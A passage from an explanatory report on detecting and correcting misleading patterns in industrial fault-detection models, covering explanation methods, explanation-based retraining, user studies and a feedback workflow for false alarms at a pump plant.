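| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The heatmaps and concept scores may have raised some doubt, since they lowered the median rating by a point, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the concept scores led to rejection. These scores measure how much the output depends on a feature that someone has named in advance, such as stripes, so they can't reveal a pattern that nobody has thought to test.

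The heatmaps also produced false alarms. On X-rays with a hospital tag, they often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it. A developer who trusted such a heatmap might change a model that did not need correcting.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown patterns. It proposes judging a method by how much its explanations differ between affected and unaffected models. This can show that the explanations contain useful information. However, a plant with a single pump model has no unaffected model to compare it with, and a measurable difference may be too subtle for people to notice.

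Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their results apply to sensor data recorded over time. Until someone tests this, a developer would do well to ask technicians what the model might be wrongly relying on, such as the hall temperature, the season or the identity of the pump, and test each possibility. Technicians know which pumps have unusual sensors and which repairs always happen during the summer shutdown.

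### Turning corrections into training data

Once someone identifies a misleading pattern, the developer can use that knowledge in training. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods in which users respond to a model's explanations as well as its outputs.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) presents CAIPI, an early method that turns a corrected explanation into extra training examples. If a technician marks hall temperature as irrelevant to a false alarm, software could copy the record several times, change the hall temperature in each copy and keep the label "healthy". A model trained on these copies should be less likely to connect a warm hall with a fault.

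Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Right on Time*, add a penalty to the training instead. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its prediction error, called the loss. Their method reduces a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RA}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{D}\sum_{x}\bigl(e(x)\,a(x)\bigr)^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RA}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $D$ is the number of records, and $e(x)$ contains the attribution scores for record $x$. The user's marks $a(x)$ are 1 for every part of the record that the model should ignore and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the technician has marked hall temperature and its score is 0.20, it adds 0.04 to the sum. Halving the score cuts this to 0.01. Unmarked inputs add nothing.

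Kraus and colleagues recorded sensor data from an industrial metal press, where the signal changes with the number of strokes per minute. A model meant to detect faulty production could rely on those changes instead of signs of a defect. Users can mark misleading stretches of the signal or misleading frequencies, and one mark can often apply to many recordings. The researchers report that the method steered models away from the misleading signals. A developer should still change the marked parts of the signal and check that the model's output stays the same.

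Correction is also harder when the relevant cases are rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods for image models when data were scarce. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. But many methods needed labels showing which examples contained the misleading pattern, and with few counterexamples the researchers could not reliably choose the best settings. At the pump, the counterexamples would be healthy bearings in a hot hall and worn ones in a cold hall, and a plant may have very few of either.

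#### Corrections without retraining

Some models can learn from a person just marking a decision as wrong. The inspection model that Abbas and colleagues used stores small patches from images of good products and flags an image if any part of it is too different from them. When a quality engineer marks a flagged image as normal, the software adds the image's unfamiliar patches to the store, and the change takes effect immediately.

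The researchers started with ten good images for each of 15 product categories and simulated the engineer's verdicts. The corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a model built from the full training set. In a test on toothbrushes, all the improvement came from correcting false alarms and none from correcting missed defects. A plant therefore can't assume that feedback on false alarms will also help its model find more defects.

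#### What happened when people made the changes

The corrections in the CAIPI experiments were also simulated. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) provides better evidence about people, although its 74 participants corrected the training data directly instead of marking errors in an explanation. The participants were doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, who saw explanations of a model that predicts diabetes and had ten minutes to improve it. Half could choose which inputs and ranges of values the model learned from, while the others could only select from corrections the software proposed.

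In the group with direct control, 84% of participants made the model more accurate, compared with 67% in the other group. On average, though, nearly three in ten of their attempts did not improve the model, and some participants worried about damaging medical data. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend providing a way to undo changes and having colleagues and AI specialists review them.

An earlier study, *EXMOS* (2024), suggests that people need to see the data as well as the attributions. Of the participants who saw explanations of both the model and its training data, 89% improved the model, compared with 59% and 40% in the groups that saw only one kind. In separate interviews, 16 of 30 healthcare workers found explanations of the model alone insufficient and hard to act on. The measured improvements may be too high, because participants could try repeatedly and keep the version that scored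 best on the same test data, and some versions will have scored well by luck.

### Who does what after a false alarm

Abbas and colleagues note that a model correction can take weeks or months in regulated factories. A plant can shorten that time by agreeing in advance on what each person contributes.

The operator overrides the alarm and records the time, what the screen showed and why they disagreed. The override should not become a training label by itself, because the operator may be wrong.

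The technician then checks the pump's physical condition and the sensors. A note such as "Bearing tested, no wear; thermometer reading matches sensor" is far more useful to a developer than "false alarm". Technicians should also record alarms that turned out to be right and breakdowns that happened without an alarm. If the developer receives only false alarms, retraining could just make the model raise fewer alarms. EDF already collects similar feedback. Its experts accept or reject alerts in a daily report, and their verdicts become labels for retraining.

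The developer looks for the source of the error, changes the data or the model, and tests the result on records that were not used in the correction. Abbas and colleagues found that in the categories where corrections made their model worse on new images, its accuracy on the reviewed images still rose. A developer who checked only the reviewed images would have thought the model was improving.

Suppose the old pump model raised 20 false alarms on the test records and missed one fault, while the corrected model raises eight and misses three. If each false alarm leads to an unnecessary shutdown costing €5,000, the correction saves €60,000, so it is worth keeping only if each of the two extra missed faults costs less than €30,000. The developer needs to get the cost of a missed fault from the plant's managers, and should keep the old model ready in case the new one does worse in use. *Interactive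 Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt et al., 2024) also lists reversibility among its principles for such systems, because feedback can make a model worse. Another principle is to show people what their feedback changed, so the operator who reported the false alarm should hear what the developer did about it.
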